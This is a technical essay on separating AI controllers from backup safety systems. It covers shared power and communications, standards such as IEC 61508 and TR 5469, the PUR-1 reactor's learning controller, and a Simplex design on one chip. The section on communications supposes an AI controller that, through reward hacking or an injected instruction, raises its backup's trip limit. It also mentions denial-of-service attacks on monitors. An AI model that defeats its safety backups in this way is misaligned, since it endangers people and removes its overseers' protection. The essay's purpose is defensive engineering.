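# Keeping AI faults out of backup safety systems: separate control logic, communications and power

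## What is kept apart, and how a fault can cross

When an AI system controls a machine, engineers often add a second, much simpler system to bring the machine to a safe state if the AI goes wrong. Chemical plants, reactors and railways have had such protective systems alongside their ordinary controls for decades, and the field that deals with them is called functional safety. It is hard to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, or to guarantee its performance, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) notes at the start. Engineers know this technical report from two international standards bodies as TR 5469. When the controller is an AI, safety therefore depends more on the protective system, which is useful only if it still works when the AI fails. If the two share a processor, a network or a power supply, one fault may disable both.

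For example, an electric heater might warm liquid in a steel vessel. A computer running a neural network reads a temperature probe and adjusts the heater to hold the liquid at 80 °C. The liquid becomes dangerous above 110 °C. A second probe feeds a small electronic circuit, which opens a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) in the heater's supply cable if the temperature exceeds a fixed limit of 95 °C. The limit is 15 degrees below the danger point because the heater stays hot for a while after the current stops.

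The numbers are invented but the set-up is realistic. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes a machine-learning controller for the level of a tank in the chemical industry. Its developers tried machine learning because a classic controller could not do the job. Bye, who works on nuclear safety in Norway, says a nuclear plant would need to confine such a controller to a few inputs and outputs, so that engineers can test it for exactly that use, and leave the consequences of any remaining failure to a backup safety system.

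A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. For the vessel, the safety function is cutting the heat, and the safe state is having the heater off. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event, so a cut-out for overheating does not count as protection against a leak. The second probe, the circuit and the contactor are the backup, which chemical engineers call a safety instrumented system. They also form a channel, which is one complete path from sensor through logic to actuator. The first probe, the neural network and the heater's power regulator form another channel.

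The AI channel and the backup channel can fail together in two ways. In fault propagation, a fault in one channel causes a failure in the other through something that connects them, as when the AI computer short-circuits and lowers the voltage of a power supply that the backup also uses. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables both channels although neither affects the other. For example, a pipe might burst over the cabinet that holds them.

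Engineers distinguish between freedom from interference and independence. Freedom from interference means that a less critical component cannot cause a more critical one to fail, so here it only rules out faults that spread from the AI to the backup. Independence is stricter, because it requires that the failure of one channel not make the failure of the other more likely for any reason. In symbols, P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails), and engineers can multiply the two failure probabilities together only if this holds. A backup that shares no wires with the AI computer has freedom from interference, but a burst pipe could still disable both. It is easy to prove freedom from interference and then mistakenly multiply the probabilities as if the channels were independent.

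### Control logic

In the simplest fault, the neural network wrongly commands full power when the vessel is already at 94 °C. This does not affect the backup, because the contactor is wired in series with the power regulator and the AI has no connection to the contactor. Current flows only while both devices let it through. Series wiring is about the simplest form of priority logic, the rule or circuit that determines which command an actuator follows when two controllers send conflicting ones. A cheaper design would drop the contactor and have both controllers send commands to the regulator, where a few lines of software would pick the lower one. A bug in those lines, or a regulator that jams at full power, would then defeat both channels.

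A less obvious drawback of sharing the contactor is that the AI can disable the backup even when each of its commands is correct. If the AI controls the heat by switching it on and off every few seconds, the contacts wear and may eventually weld shut. The backup then can't open them to cut the heat.

The AI's output can also be late or missing. If the AI computer freezes, the regulator holds the last value it received, which may be full power. The cut-out still works because it takes its own temperature reading, but a backup that acts only when the AI computer reports a problem would not act. Designers who need a signal from the AI usually add a watchdog, a timer that trips unless a fresh signal arrives regularly. However, another program on the computer can keep sending that signal after the control program has frozen.

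Running the backup as a program on the AI's computer is tempting because it saves a separate machine, but the two programs then share memory and processor time. Suppose the temperature check has to run ten times a second. If the neural network occupies the processor for two seconds with an unusual calculation, the check misses about twenty runs. If the AI program uses up the memory, the operating system may shut down the check. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, can guarantee each program its own share of memory and processor time.

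However, the two programs still run on the same hardware. TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that hardware faults can change the order in which a program runs, cause memory errors, interfere with sensor inputs or damage the outputs directly. A software partition does not stop a failing chip from doing this to both programs. The same concern applies to the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor switches from a capable but untrusted controller to a simple trusted one, when both controllers are on the same chip.

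A faulty sensor can affect both the AI and the backup if they share it, although sensors are where separation most often looks unnecessary, since two probes in one liquid should agree. If a single probe serves both channels and reads 20 °C low, the AI will hold the liquid at 100 °C when the reading is 80 °C. The backup receives the same reading and does nothing. By the time it reads 95 °C, the liquid is at 115 °C. This can happen without the AI making a mistake or any fault spreading from it to the backup.

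Designers can also introduce the same error into both channels. If an engineer takes the danger point from the wrong data sheet and uses it both to train the network and to set the cut-out, both channels will have the error even though their hardware is separate. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, meaning one that follows deterministically from its cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documents. The usual remedy is diversity, the use of different designs, technologies or teams so that channels are less likely to share a flaw. For redundant AI components, TR 5469 suggests measures including separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensing.

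Using a different model or program in the backup helps less than one might expect. Adversarial examples, inputs with tiny crafted changes that make a model give a wrong answer, generally carry over from one model architecture to another, and even separately written conventional programs can fail on the same inputs. For a vessel, it is probably better to keep AI out of the backup and use a circuit with one fixed limit, which has no training data and so can't share a fault that comes from it.

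### Communications

Data links between the AI computer and the backup are usually added for a good reason, such as showing operators both temperatures on one screen or giving the AI a second reading so it controls better. But the link also carries faults. A program that resends the same message thousands of times a second can fill a network, and if the backup's probe reports over that network, its reading arrives late or not at all. The backup then either works from an old temperature or trips unnecessarily. A dedicated wire from the probe to the backup prevents this.

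Corrupted data can cross from one channel to the other even when network traffic is light. Suppose both channels use the same file to convert the probes' voltages into temperatures, and the AI's program overwrites that calibration file with wrong values. Every message still arrives on time, and the usual checks for damage in transit pass because the values were wrong before they were sent.

A fault can cross through a changed setting even when all the electronics work correctly. An AI with write access to the backup can raise the backup's limit from 95 °C to 150 °C with a valid command. That command might come from a software bug, from an instruction that somebody has slipped into the AI's inputs, or from the AI's training objective. TR 5469 has a clause on reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well that breaks constraints its designers took for granted. A controller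 rewarded for uninterrupted heating would score better with the limit at 150 °C. This route deserves more attention with AI than with older controllers, which send only the commands that a programmer wrote for them.

The surest defence is a backup with no settings that software can change. In a simple circuit, a fixed resistor can set the limit, which then has to be changed by hand. If the backup is programmable, designers can protect its settings with a physical key switch, or connect it to the AI through a data diode, which lets data flow in only one direction. With the diode pointing outwards, the backup can send readings to the AI and the operators' screen, but no commands or floods of data can come back through it.

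A diode protects only the link it is installed on. A technician who plugs a laptop into the backup once a year opens another path, and if an AI tool drafted the settings on that laptop, the AI can still change the backup, though only when the technician connects. Bye asks whether "hidden links" of this kind connect the plant to systems that seem to lie outside the control loop. He points to maintenance, which engineers have long recognised as a source of faults that lie dormant until the equipment is needed.

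### Power

An AI computer's processors may draw little current at one moment and several times as much the next, which makes the voltage of a weak supply sag. A short circuit inside the computer is worse, because it pulls the voltage of a shared supply towards zero until a fuse blows. Even a brief dip can restart a small electronic circuit, which then cannot detect anything until it has finished starting up. Separate power units for the AI and the backup protect against this, but only up to the point where their supplies join, so two units plugged into the same wall socket still share everything behind it.

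Signal wires can carry power faults too. If the backup reports its reading over a copper wire and a fault puts mains voltage on the far end, that voltage reaches the backup. An isolation device passes the signal but blocks damaging voltages and currents. One common type converts the signal to light and back inside one small component.

Grounding is easier to overlook. Electronic circuits measure voltages against a shared reference, usually a ground wire, and a heavy current through that wire shifts the reference for everything attached to it. A type K thermocouple, a common temperature probe, produces only about 0.04 millivolts per degree. If current returning from the AI computer shifts the backup's reference by 0.6 millivolts, the temperature reading moves by roughly 15 degrees. That error is as large as the vessel's entire margin between the limit and the danger point, and it can occur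 without any component failing.

Clock signals and cooling are two other shared services that people tend to leave off the wiring diagram. Digital electronics need a clock signal to run, so a watchdog that takes its signal from the computer it monitors will stop when that computer's clock stops. An AI computer also gives off a lot of heat. If it shares a cabinet with the backup and the fan fails, both can overheat.

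### When losing power is safe

Current through a coil holds the vessel's contactor closed against a spring. If the current stops for any reason, including a dead supply, a cut wire or a blown fuse, the spring opens the contactor and the heating ends, leaving the vessel in its safe state. This design, in which loss of power triggers the safety function, is called de-energise to trip.

A backup of this type therefore needs very little from its power supply, but the supply must fail by losing voltage rather than surging. A surge can destroy the transistor that feeds the coil, leaving it permanently conducting, and the contactor then stays closed. A partial dip is also a problem, because a contactor will often stay closed at a much lower voltage than it needed to close, perhaps one too low for the circuit to keep comparing temperatures. Each harmless interruption of the supply also halts production,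 and operators who lose a batch every week have a motive to bypass the cut-out.

If the liquid instead reacts and produces its own heat, switching off the heater is not enough, and the backup has to run a cooling pump, perhaps for an hour. A car at speed poses the same problem, because its safe state is at rest off the road, and getting there takes several seconds of steering and braking. Backups like these need energy when the main supply may have failed, so they need their own battery, their own cables, and a charging connection that cannot pass a fault from the main side. Somebody also has to check that the battery holds its charge. Safety functions that need power to act account for nearly all the expense of electrical separation.

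### What a shared cause costs

Suppose the vessel has two cut-out channels, each with its own probe, circuit and contactor, and either can stop the heat. Each channel fails on one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the backup has to act). If their failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million.

Reliability engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes both channels at once and that the rest occur independently. With p for the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is

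βp + ((1 − β)p)²

For p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the shared term is 0.00005 and the independent term is about 0.0000009. The total is about 5.1 joint failures in 100,000 demands, roughly fifty times the figure for independent channels. The 5% is illustrative, but the independent term is so small that shared causes produce most joint failures once β exceeds about 0.1%. A third channel would barely help, since in this model the shared failures would affect it too. Making each channel twice as reliable would only halve the joint figure, whereas it would cut the figure to a quarter if the channels were independent. Money spent on finding and removing the shared cause would reduce joint failures far more.

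The model combines every shared cause into one number that somebody has to estimate, which is an obvious weakness. It works best for random breakdowns of similar hardware. When both channels run the same flawed program, β is 1 for any input that triggers the flaw, and the second copy adds no protection.

The same reasoning applies between the AI and its backup. Suppose the AI overheats the vessel ten times a year and a single cut-out fails on one demand in 1,000. That gives one accident in a hundred years. If engineers move the cut-out's program onto the AI's computer, and 2% of the faults that make the AI overheat the vessel then also stop the cut-out, the accident rate rises to about one in five years. Engineers could test the cut-out by itself for a long time and find only the one failure in 1,000.

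### What the standards require

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 handles separation mainly by putting the burden of proof on engineers. If a system performs both safety and other functions, they must treat all of its hardware and software as safety-related unless they can show that a failure of the other functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. The standard calls this independence, though the test is closer to freedom from interference. An ordinary control system may stay outside the safety requirements if it is separate from and independent of the backup, but its owner may not then claim that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. A neural network that runs the vessel's heater would normally fall under that rule.

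The third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Its part on hardware and systems was registered as a final draft on 29 May 2026.

The established functional-safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. TR 5469 was an attempt to fill this gap. One of the three uses it covers is a non-AI safety function for equipment that an AI controls. Its architecture clause proposes a backup designed with "non-AI" techniques, either an alternative controller or a simple power-off, and a monitor that switches to the backup. The monitor may contain AI, but its designers must then justify how independent it is of the system it monitors. For equipment that responds slowly, the monitor must also act early enough to reach the safe state, as the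 95 °C limit on the vessel does.

TR 5469 also sorts AI by how closely it is involved with a safety function. At usage level D, "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", for example through a sandbox or hypervisor, keeps the AI from affecting the safety function. Engineers can then apply the existing standards whatever class of AI they use, including the class that nobody knows how to assure adequately, and the AI may keep learning in service. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report allows learning only during development at this level, and it gives no method for using that class of AI.

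The report's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. On a plain reading, that describes the vessel's neural network, because its mistakes determine how often the cut-out has to act. Using a heater too weak to push the liquid past 95 °C might move the network to level D, since the AI could then no longer create a demand, but better cables would not. The AI therefore affects safety through the equipment itself, which no isolation device or data diode can prevent.

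ISO and IEC are replacing the report with a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for part 1, describes requirements that cover non-AI safety functions around AI systems and are for use alongside the existing standards. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains worked examples.

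Kindermann (2025) told a mailing list of safety engineers, in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, that the drafting group had met in Sydney in October 2025. Kindermann, who heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expected that anyone defending AI in a safety function at that time would be asked why they took the risk. He could also imagine someday having to explain why he had left it out.

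As of December 2026, the latest stage publicly recorded for part 3 is in the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which shows that comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. This is an early stage, with more votes needed before publication, and the catalogues show no published version of the other two parts. Designers who want international guidance on putting a conventional backup around an AI controller still have to rely on TR 5469, which offers advice but sets no requirements.

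## A research reactor adjusted by a learning program: PUR-1

Researchers in Idaho have used a computer program to adjust the power of a working nuclear reactor in Indiana. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, which means it improved by trial and error against a score. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government research centre, announced the experiment on 13 July 2026 in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor*. INL's partners were the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Purdue University, which owns the reactor. The reactor, PUR-1, dates from 1962, sits in a pool about 5 metres deep and may produce at most 12 kW of heat, roughly as much as a small domestic boiler.

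The team began with a conventional control loop that adjusted the power automatically. It then added the reinforcement-learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The controller only had to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady without anyone at Purdue moving a control rod by hand. Chris Ritter, who directs INL's scientific computing and AI division, said the reactor's own safety controls "always have the final say in this experiment". Purdue has published enough about its wiring to check that statement in some detail.

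### The path of a command

Each command starts with measurements from PUR-1's sensors, which feed an industrial controller that handles more than 2,000 signals and stores them on a data server. The server forwards them to a digital twin, a computer model of the reactor updated with live measurements. In the INL experiment, high-performance computers in Idaho calculated how far to move a rod. INL's data platform, DeepLynx, then delivered the instruction over a network that included a Microsoft cloud site in Virginia.

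*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the rod as a stack of indium foils in a sealed plastic container, mounted on an aluminium extension. It is not one of the reactor's three control rods. Indium absorbs neutrons and the container displaces water, so moving the rod changes the reactor's power slightly. A small industrial computer, called a programmable logic controller (PLC), receives the command and drives the motor that moves the rod. The rod, motor, PLC and a few temperature sensors make up a test rig called CERVEROS, which hangs in the reactor pool but has its own controls.

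The reactor's neutron detectors register the change in power, the new readings go to the twin, and the loop starts again. The Purdue team allows one second for each loop, to match the reactor's own controller. Encrypting and sending the signals takes about 0.39 seconds on average, which leaves 0.61 seconds for everything else. If the network drops data, a Kalman filter fills the gap with an estimate from a model of the reactor.

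The rig measures the rod's position with ultrasound, and echoes from nearby objects sometimes produced false readings, so the team moved the sensor and averaged its readings. A learned controller that acted on a false reading would have moved the rod by the wrong amount, however well it was trained.

### What the data diode blocks

The reactor's data leave through a data diode, and the twin's commands return only to CERVEROS, so the reactor's own control system receives nothing from the AI. A flood of messages, a corrupted file or a malicious command on the AI's side would be blocked by the diode or reach only the indium rod. An intruder who took over the cloud site could likewise move only that one weak rod.

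The diode predates the AI. In 2017 Purdue asked permission to replace the reactor's ageing electronics, some of which still used vacuum tubes. Its application, Purdue University's *Submission of License Amendment Request, PUR-1, Docket 50-182* (2017), already included a diode between the reactor's network and a second workstation for research and teaching. Only senior licensed staff with a key can change the limits at which the reactor shuts down, and they may set these limits lower than the licensed values but never higher.

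However, the AI can still affect the reactor through the water. When it moves the indium rod, the number of neutrons in the core changes, and so do the readings on every detector. The experiment depends on this. The damage the AI can do this way is limited because the rod has only a weak effect on the reaction, and careful cabling would not make up for a strong rod.

Even with the diode in place, the twin can affect the reactor through its operators. It shows them a forecast of the reactor's behaviour and recommends actions, and its chatbot answers questions about the operating rules from logs and technical documents. Theos and colleagues tested the twin as a decision aid over a full operating cycle, and its power predictions differed from the measurements by 9.2% on average. An operator who trusts a bad recommendation can move the real control rods. This is one of the hidden links that Bye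 warns about, and it probably deserves as much attention as the network, because the twin is partly meant to advise operators.

### How the rods fall

The shutdown system does not depend on the operator or the AI being right. Two of PUR-1's three control rods hang from electromagnets. A motor raises and lowers each magnet, and the rod moves with it as long as current flows through the coil.

The magnets' current comes from a single supply and passes through a long series of relays, any one of which can break the circuit. Four neutron channels, each with its own detector and electronics, have relays in this circuit, as do the radiation monitors, the manual shutdown buttons and the PLC that runs the reactor's ordinary controls. When the circuit breaks, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core under gravity. Reactor engineers call this emergency shutdown a scram. The rods must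 reach the bottom of the core less than one second after the signal. Inserting one rod by a third of its length is enough to start the shutdown.

This de-energise-to-trip design uses the same simple priority logic as the contactor on the heated vessel. The control system can command the motors to pull upwards, but once the magnets have released, the motors have nothing to lift.

Purdue backed this up with a short calculation. When a reactor's power grows exponentially, its period T is the time in which the power multiplies by e, about 2.72. Starting from a power P₀, the power after t seconds is

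P(t) = P₀e^(t/T)

Purdue started from the 12 kW limit and added 50% in case the instruments read low, which gives 18 kW. It then assumed the worst the control system could do, which is to put every rod at the top of its travel instantly. The licence caps the reactor's excess reactivity (roughly, how far each generation of neutrons can outnumber the last) at 0.6%. According to Purdue, that produces a period of one second. If the rods take one second to drop, the power reaches

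18 × e¹ = 48.9 kW

and if the scram also starts 0.6 seconds late, it reaches

18 × e^1.6 = 89.2 kW

Purdue found that water at the fuel plate it analysed does not begin to boil even at 89.2 kW. The calculation is pessimistic in some respects. It assumes the falling rods have no effect until they reach the bottom. It also leaves out the channels that trip when the power rises by 14% per second. In so fast a rise, those channels would act well before the power reached its limit.

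The argument's best feature is that it does not depend on an estimate of how often the control system goes wrong. Purdue assumes that the system goes wrong in the worst possible way, so the result is the same whether the cause is a tired operator, a virus or a neural network.

It depends heavily on the 0.6% cap. Most neutrons in a reactor appear at the moment an atom splits, but a small fraction emerge seconds later from the fragments. Theos and colleagues calculate that fraction as 0.75% for PUR-1. While the excess stays below that fraction, the chain reaction needs the late neutrons to grow, so the power rises over seconds. Above it, the power can multiply in a small fraction of a second, too fast for a falling rod to stop.

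If staff measured the excess reactivity with the indium rod in the core and the AI then pulled the rod out, the true excess would be higher than measured. PUR-1's licence also limits the reactivity of experiments, and that limit has to keep the rod weak enough. The Purdue team has measured the rod's strength along its travel and describes its effect as small. But Purdue told the regulator in its 2017 application that no experimental facility had control functions, and CERVEROS now comes close to having a control function.

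The new equipment went through factory tests in August 2016 and site tests that December, according to TRTR's slide presentation *PUR-1 Digital I&C Replacement* (2017). Purdue had hoped for a decision in August 2017, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, did not issue the licence amendment until 1 April 2019. Power Magazine reported in *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets 'Unprecedented' NRC License* that this was the first fully digital reactor control system licensed in the country. The NRC's covering letter, *Purdue University* (Montgomery, 2019), added a condition that Purdue test the protection and control systems before restarting the reactor. NRC staff wrote a safety evaluation to support the approval, but the figures above are the applicant's own, and approval does not mean that the NRC adopted each of them.

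### What control and protection still share

Purdue called the two systems "nearly independent" and was fairly open about the exceptions. The most important exception is the neutron signal. Each neutron channel determines independently whether to trip, and also sends its reading to the control PLC as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. This link is fairly harmless because the current carries one number and no commands. A broken wire is also easy to detect. For example, if a radiation monitor's signal falls to 2.5 milliamps, the PLC treats it as the highest possible radiation level and shuts the reactor down.

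That protects against a missing or absurd signal, but not a plausible wrong one. In October 2020 the NRC (2020) announced a special inspection after Purdue reported an error in calibrating the recently installed instruments. The reactor had at times run significantly above its licensed power in the previous few months. The following February the agency sent Purdue a notice of violation, *Purdue University Reactor* (2021).

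This is the same shared-probe problem as in the heated vessel, but in a real reactor. If the channels read low, the operator, the power trips and any AI that uses the same detectors all rely on power readings that are too low. Purdue's 2017 claim that its series-wired trips eliminated "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures" was too strong. Series wiring protects against a relay or channel that fails alone, but not against an error that people have built into all of them.

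Purdue conceded in *Technical Specification Change Evaluation*, which it wrote after the inspection began, that the reactor might not scram at the true limit if the channels were miscalibrated. It then listed protections that do not depend on measuring absolute power accurately. The rate-of-rise trip depends only on how fast power rises. A radiation monitor at the top of the pool is calibrated separately, against an external source. The operator can also intervene, since power rising 15% per second from 100 W would take more than 30 seconds to pass 12 kW.

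The 50% allowance in the 2017 calculation gives some idea of the margin. If the true power were 2.7 times the displayed power, a trip at a displayed 12 kW would come at about 33 kW, and one second of growth would take the reactor to about 89 kW, the highest power in Purdue's boiling check. The calculation doesn't cover a larger error, though the fuel might still withstand one.

Testing before the restart could not easily have caught such an error, because Purdue has to run the reactor to calibrate its power readings. It irradiates metal foils in the core and measures how radioactive they become. In November 2020 NRC staff pointed out that the licence now contradicted itself, because it barred Purdue from running the reactor until the instruments were calibrated.

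The magnet circuit is also shared, because it includes a relay in the control PLC. Purdue argues that a relay in series can only add another way to shut the reactor down, since the other relays still work if the PLC's relay sticks closed. This is sound for the relays but less so for the wires. The magnets need only 22 to 50 milliamps, so a damaged cable that fed stray current into the circuit beyond the last relay could in principle hold the rods up.

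A fault of that kind is more likely because control and protection share the same cabinets and their wiring is mixed together. To reduce the chance of damage, Purdue tags the critical cables, uses flame-rated insulation, and keeps the equipment off the floor in case of flooding. It seems to have accepted the arrangement mainly because most damage breaks a circuit, and a broken magnet circuit is safe. If the magnets did stay energised, the motors could still drive the rods down, but Purdue does not count on that in its safety analysis.

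PUR-1 has two battery-backed power supplies, which is more separation than one might expect in such a small installation. One feeds the neutron channels and radiation monitors, and the other feeds the rest of the system. However, all the protection equipment depends on one unit, and both units draw on the building's supply. Purdue argued convincingly that a loss of power drops the rods, but a surge could damage several protection channels together without cutting the magnet current. The units correct for input voltages between 83 and 145 volts, so the remaining concern is a larger surge or a fault inside the unit that feeds the protection equipment.

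Each supply also has a network connection to the control PLC, so operators can see its condition. Purdue says elsewhere that the neutron readings are the only communication between the two systems, apart from some relays whose status the PLC monitors. The supply connection appears to be another link between them. It is probably harmless at PUR-1, because even a command to switch the supply off would shut the reactor down.

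Protection also depends on a program in the control system in one start-up scenario. The control PLC blocks the rods from rising unless a detector counts at least two neutrons per second, which shows that the small neutron source used for starting is in place. Purdue warns that without the source, the reactor could enter the fast regime at very low power, and the rods would then fall too slowly to keep it within its power limits. This warning may be overcautious, because the 0.6% cap should keep the reactor out of the fast regime altogether. The INL experiment concerned steady running rather than start-up.

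### What a power reactor would have to do

Research reactors follow NRC guidance written for non-power reactors, and Purdue drafted much of its application directly from that guidance. Power reactors face stricter rules. NRC staff apply several criteria to their safety equipment, including General Design Criterion 24, on separating protection from control. It allows protection and control systems to share components only if the protection system would still meet all its requirements after the loss of any single shared component. It also requires connections between the two systems to be limited so that they do not significantly impair safety.

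PUR-1 would do reasonably well on the first part. In automatic mode, the control system holds the power steady by reading Channel 3 and moving the third control rod, which has no magnet and plays no part in a scram. If Channel 3 alone read low, the control system would raise the true power, but Channels 2 and 4 would still trip at 12 kW.

The industry standard IEEE 603 covers cases where a single credible event could both make the control system act dangerously and disable the channels meant to protect against that action. The standard requires designers to provide other protection that the event cannot affect. According to Mitsubishi Electric's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2024), US regulations require protection systems either to be consistent with their licensing basis or to meet the 1991 edition of this standard. For an error that affects every neutron channel at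 PUR-1, the closest thing to such protection is the radiation monitor at the top of the pool.

A companion standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, covers digital computers in safety systems and requires that data links with other equipment not prevent the safety function. NRC staff have used the 2003 edition, with separate guidance on digital communications, to judge a modern protection platform. PUR-1's diode and one-way currents fit the rule on data links well. Its shared cabinets, mingled cables and single protection power supply would be much harder to justify at a power plant, where designers normally give redundant channels separate rooms, cable routes and power supplies.

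None of these rules was written with AI in mind. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US discussed the gap in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a paper they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. They sort uses of AI by how much autonomy it has and how serious its failure would be. The PUR-1 experiment seems to belong in the group with high autonomy and minor consequences. The most demanding group combines high autonomy with serious consequences, and the regulators' example is AI-optimised control and protection algorithms.

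They say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component, and that testing alone can't give significant assurance of an AI system's safety. Confidence may therefore have to come from the equipment around the AI. They suggest isolating the AI, using the simplest possible technology alongside it, and having conventional systems limit its inputs and outputs. If every output the AI can produce is safe, how it chooses one matters much less. PUR-1 comes close to this, with a weak rod limiting the output and a set of relays as the simple technology.

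One of their examples is an AI that could cause trouble without operating any controls. It analyses a power plant's maintenance records and might recommend doing less work on the turbine. The turbine would then trip more often, each trip can shut down the reactor, and the protection system would have to act more often than its designers intended. Without a failure probability for the AI, nobody can predict how many extra demands it will place on the protection system. Purdue's calculation does not need that probability for a single accident, but it does not estimate how often accidents would start.

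### Why 12 kW is an easy case

Purdue could accept so much sharing mainly because PUR-1 has little heat to remove. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, and the reactor may run with its heat exchanger switched off. In an earlier experiment that Theos and colleagues used to check their model, water near the pool's surface warmed by about 0.2 °C per hour. The worst accident in Purdue's safety analysis is the mishandling of a fuel plate, which does not involve the shutdown system.

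A reactor keeps producing heat after a scram because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. At first this heat is around 6 or 7% of the earlier power. For PUR-1 that is less than 1 kW, which the pool absorbs without a pump. A large power reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat still produces about 200 MW just after shutdown, and it needs cooling for days. After the rods drop, many plants need electricity to keep cooling the reactor, as the Swedish plant at Forsmark did when a voltage surge disabled part of its backup power.

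The AI was also easy to contain because it moved only a weak auxiliary rod. To be useful at a power plant, a learned controller would have to move more important equipment, such as the main control rods or the feedwater pumps, and the weakness of an auxiliary rod would no longer limit its mistakes. Newer designs may narrow part of the gap between research reactors and power plants. The developer of the BWRX-300, a small power reactor under NRC review, says that its passive safety features remove the need for operators to act for 72 hours after the accidents it is designed to withstand.

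## A neural network and its backup controller on one chip

PUR-1's learning program ran in Idaho, while the relays that could shut the reactor down were in Indiana. Robots and drones have no room for that much separation, and often no room for a second computer. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) therefore put a neural network and its backup on a single chip and relied mainly on a hypervisor to keep them separate. Their design follows the Simplex architecture, which is about thirty years old and was not originally developed for AI.

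### Using a controller that nobody can verify

Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex for factories where people were afraid to change the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a better way to run the process. The program needed only minor changes, but its author had left the company. The last attempt to modify it had stopped production, and the line manager did not want to try again.

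The standard protection was to run copies of one program on several computers and follow the majority. This does not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect, but if they upgrade the majority, the new version wins the vote even when it has a bug. Simplex lets the controllers differ, as long as the new one keeps the plant in a state from which the old one could bring it back to normal.

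In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then run a short check that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever is wrong with the fast program.

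A motor command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say whether it is the right command. Sha instead checks what state the command would put the machine in. If the simple controller could still handle that state, the command is allowed, even if it is not the right one. Sha sees the same principle in the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses control laws from the 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range where the secondary one is stable.

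This all assumes that the simple controller and the monitor run correctly and on time in every cycle. In the 1995 design, each module has its own region of memory, and the trusted part handles all outside communication, perhaps including communication with the sensors and motors. To stop a runaway program from using up the processor's time, the operating system can count the time the program uses or give the trusted part higher priority.

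Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on a personal computer that balanced a pendulum. They invited audiences to insert bugs into the control program while it ran, and the bugs could not make the balancing worse. This version tolerated only application bugs, so they used three computers to cover faults in the hardware and operating system. The three-computer version could withstand even an intruder with full administrator rights on one of the machines.

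### Two operating systems, four cores

Nesti and colleagues also began with a pendulum. In their version, a motor turns a horizontal arm, and the controller has to balance a pole that swings freely at the arm's end. They acknowledge that this doesn't require a neural network, but the pole falls quickly, which makes it a hard test of timing.

The chip, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+, has four general-purpose processor cores and an FPGA, a block of circuitry that designers can rewire after manufacture. A hypervisor called CLARE divides the chip into two virtual machines. One has three cores and 2 GB of memory and runs the neural network under Linux. The other has one core and 256 MB, and runs the backup controller and the monitor under Erika3, a small operating system built to run tasks on a fixed schedule. Neural-network software generally needs something like Linux, which is large, uses a lot of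 third-party code and has unpredictable timing.

The Linux side cannot reach the sensors or the motor. Circuits in the FPGA read the two angle sensors 16,000 times a second. Every 4 milliseconds (ms), a task on the Erika3 side calculates the angles and speeds of the arm and pole and writes these four numbers to a message port. A Linux program constantly checks the port, runs the network on the new numbers, and writes the resulting motor setting to a second port. The Erika3 side reads that setting, then sends the motor either the network's setting or the backup's.

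Each port holds only one message, and a new message replaces the old one. A faulty program that sends thousands of messages therefore can't build up a queue of stale commands.

The monitor runs every 2 ms, at a higher priority than any other task on its side. It checks whether the port contains a fresh answer, and if Linux has missed its deadline, the backup can take over. A stuck program that kept resending the same motor setting might pass this check, but the pole would soon start to fall, which the monitor also checks for.

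The neural network and its backup can still slow each other down. Processor cores on such a chip share the path to main memory and a cache, which is a small, fast store for recently used data. A neural network that works through a lot of data can push the backup's data out of the cache. The backup then has to fetch it from main memory, and its requests wait behind the network's. Giving the backup a higher priority doesn't solve this, because priority decides which program gets a core, and the backup already has its own.

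CLARE has two defences, cache partitioning and bandwidth reservation. Cache partitioning reserves part of the cache for each virtual machine, usually by placing each machine's data at memory addresses that map to a different part. Bandwidth reservation limits how much each side can use main memory. Typically the hypervisor counts a core's memory requests over a short interval and pauses the core if it uses up its allowance. Both defences are needed because requests from a partitioned cache still pass through shared buffers. Attackers can also cause this congestion deliberately. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses Simplex to keep a drone under control during denial-of-service attacks, which exhaust a system's resources.

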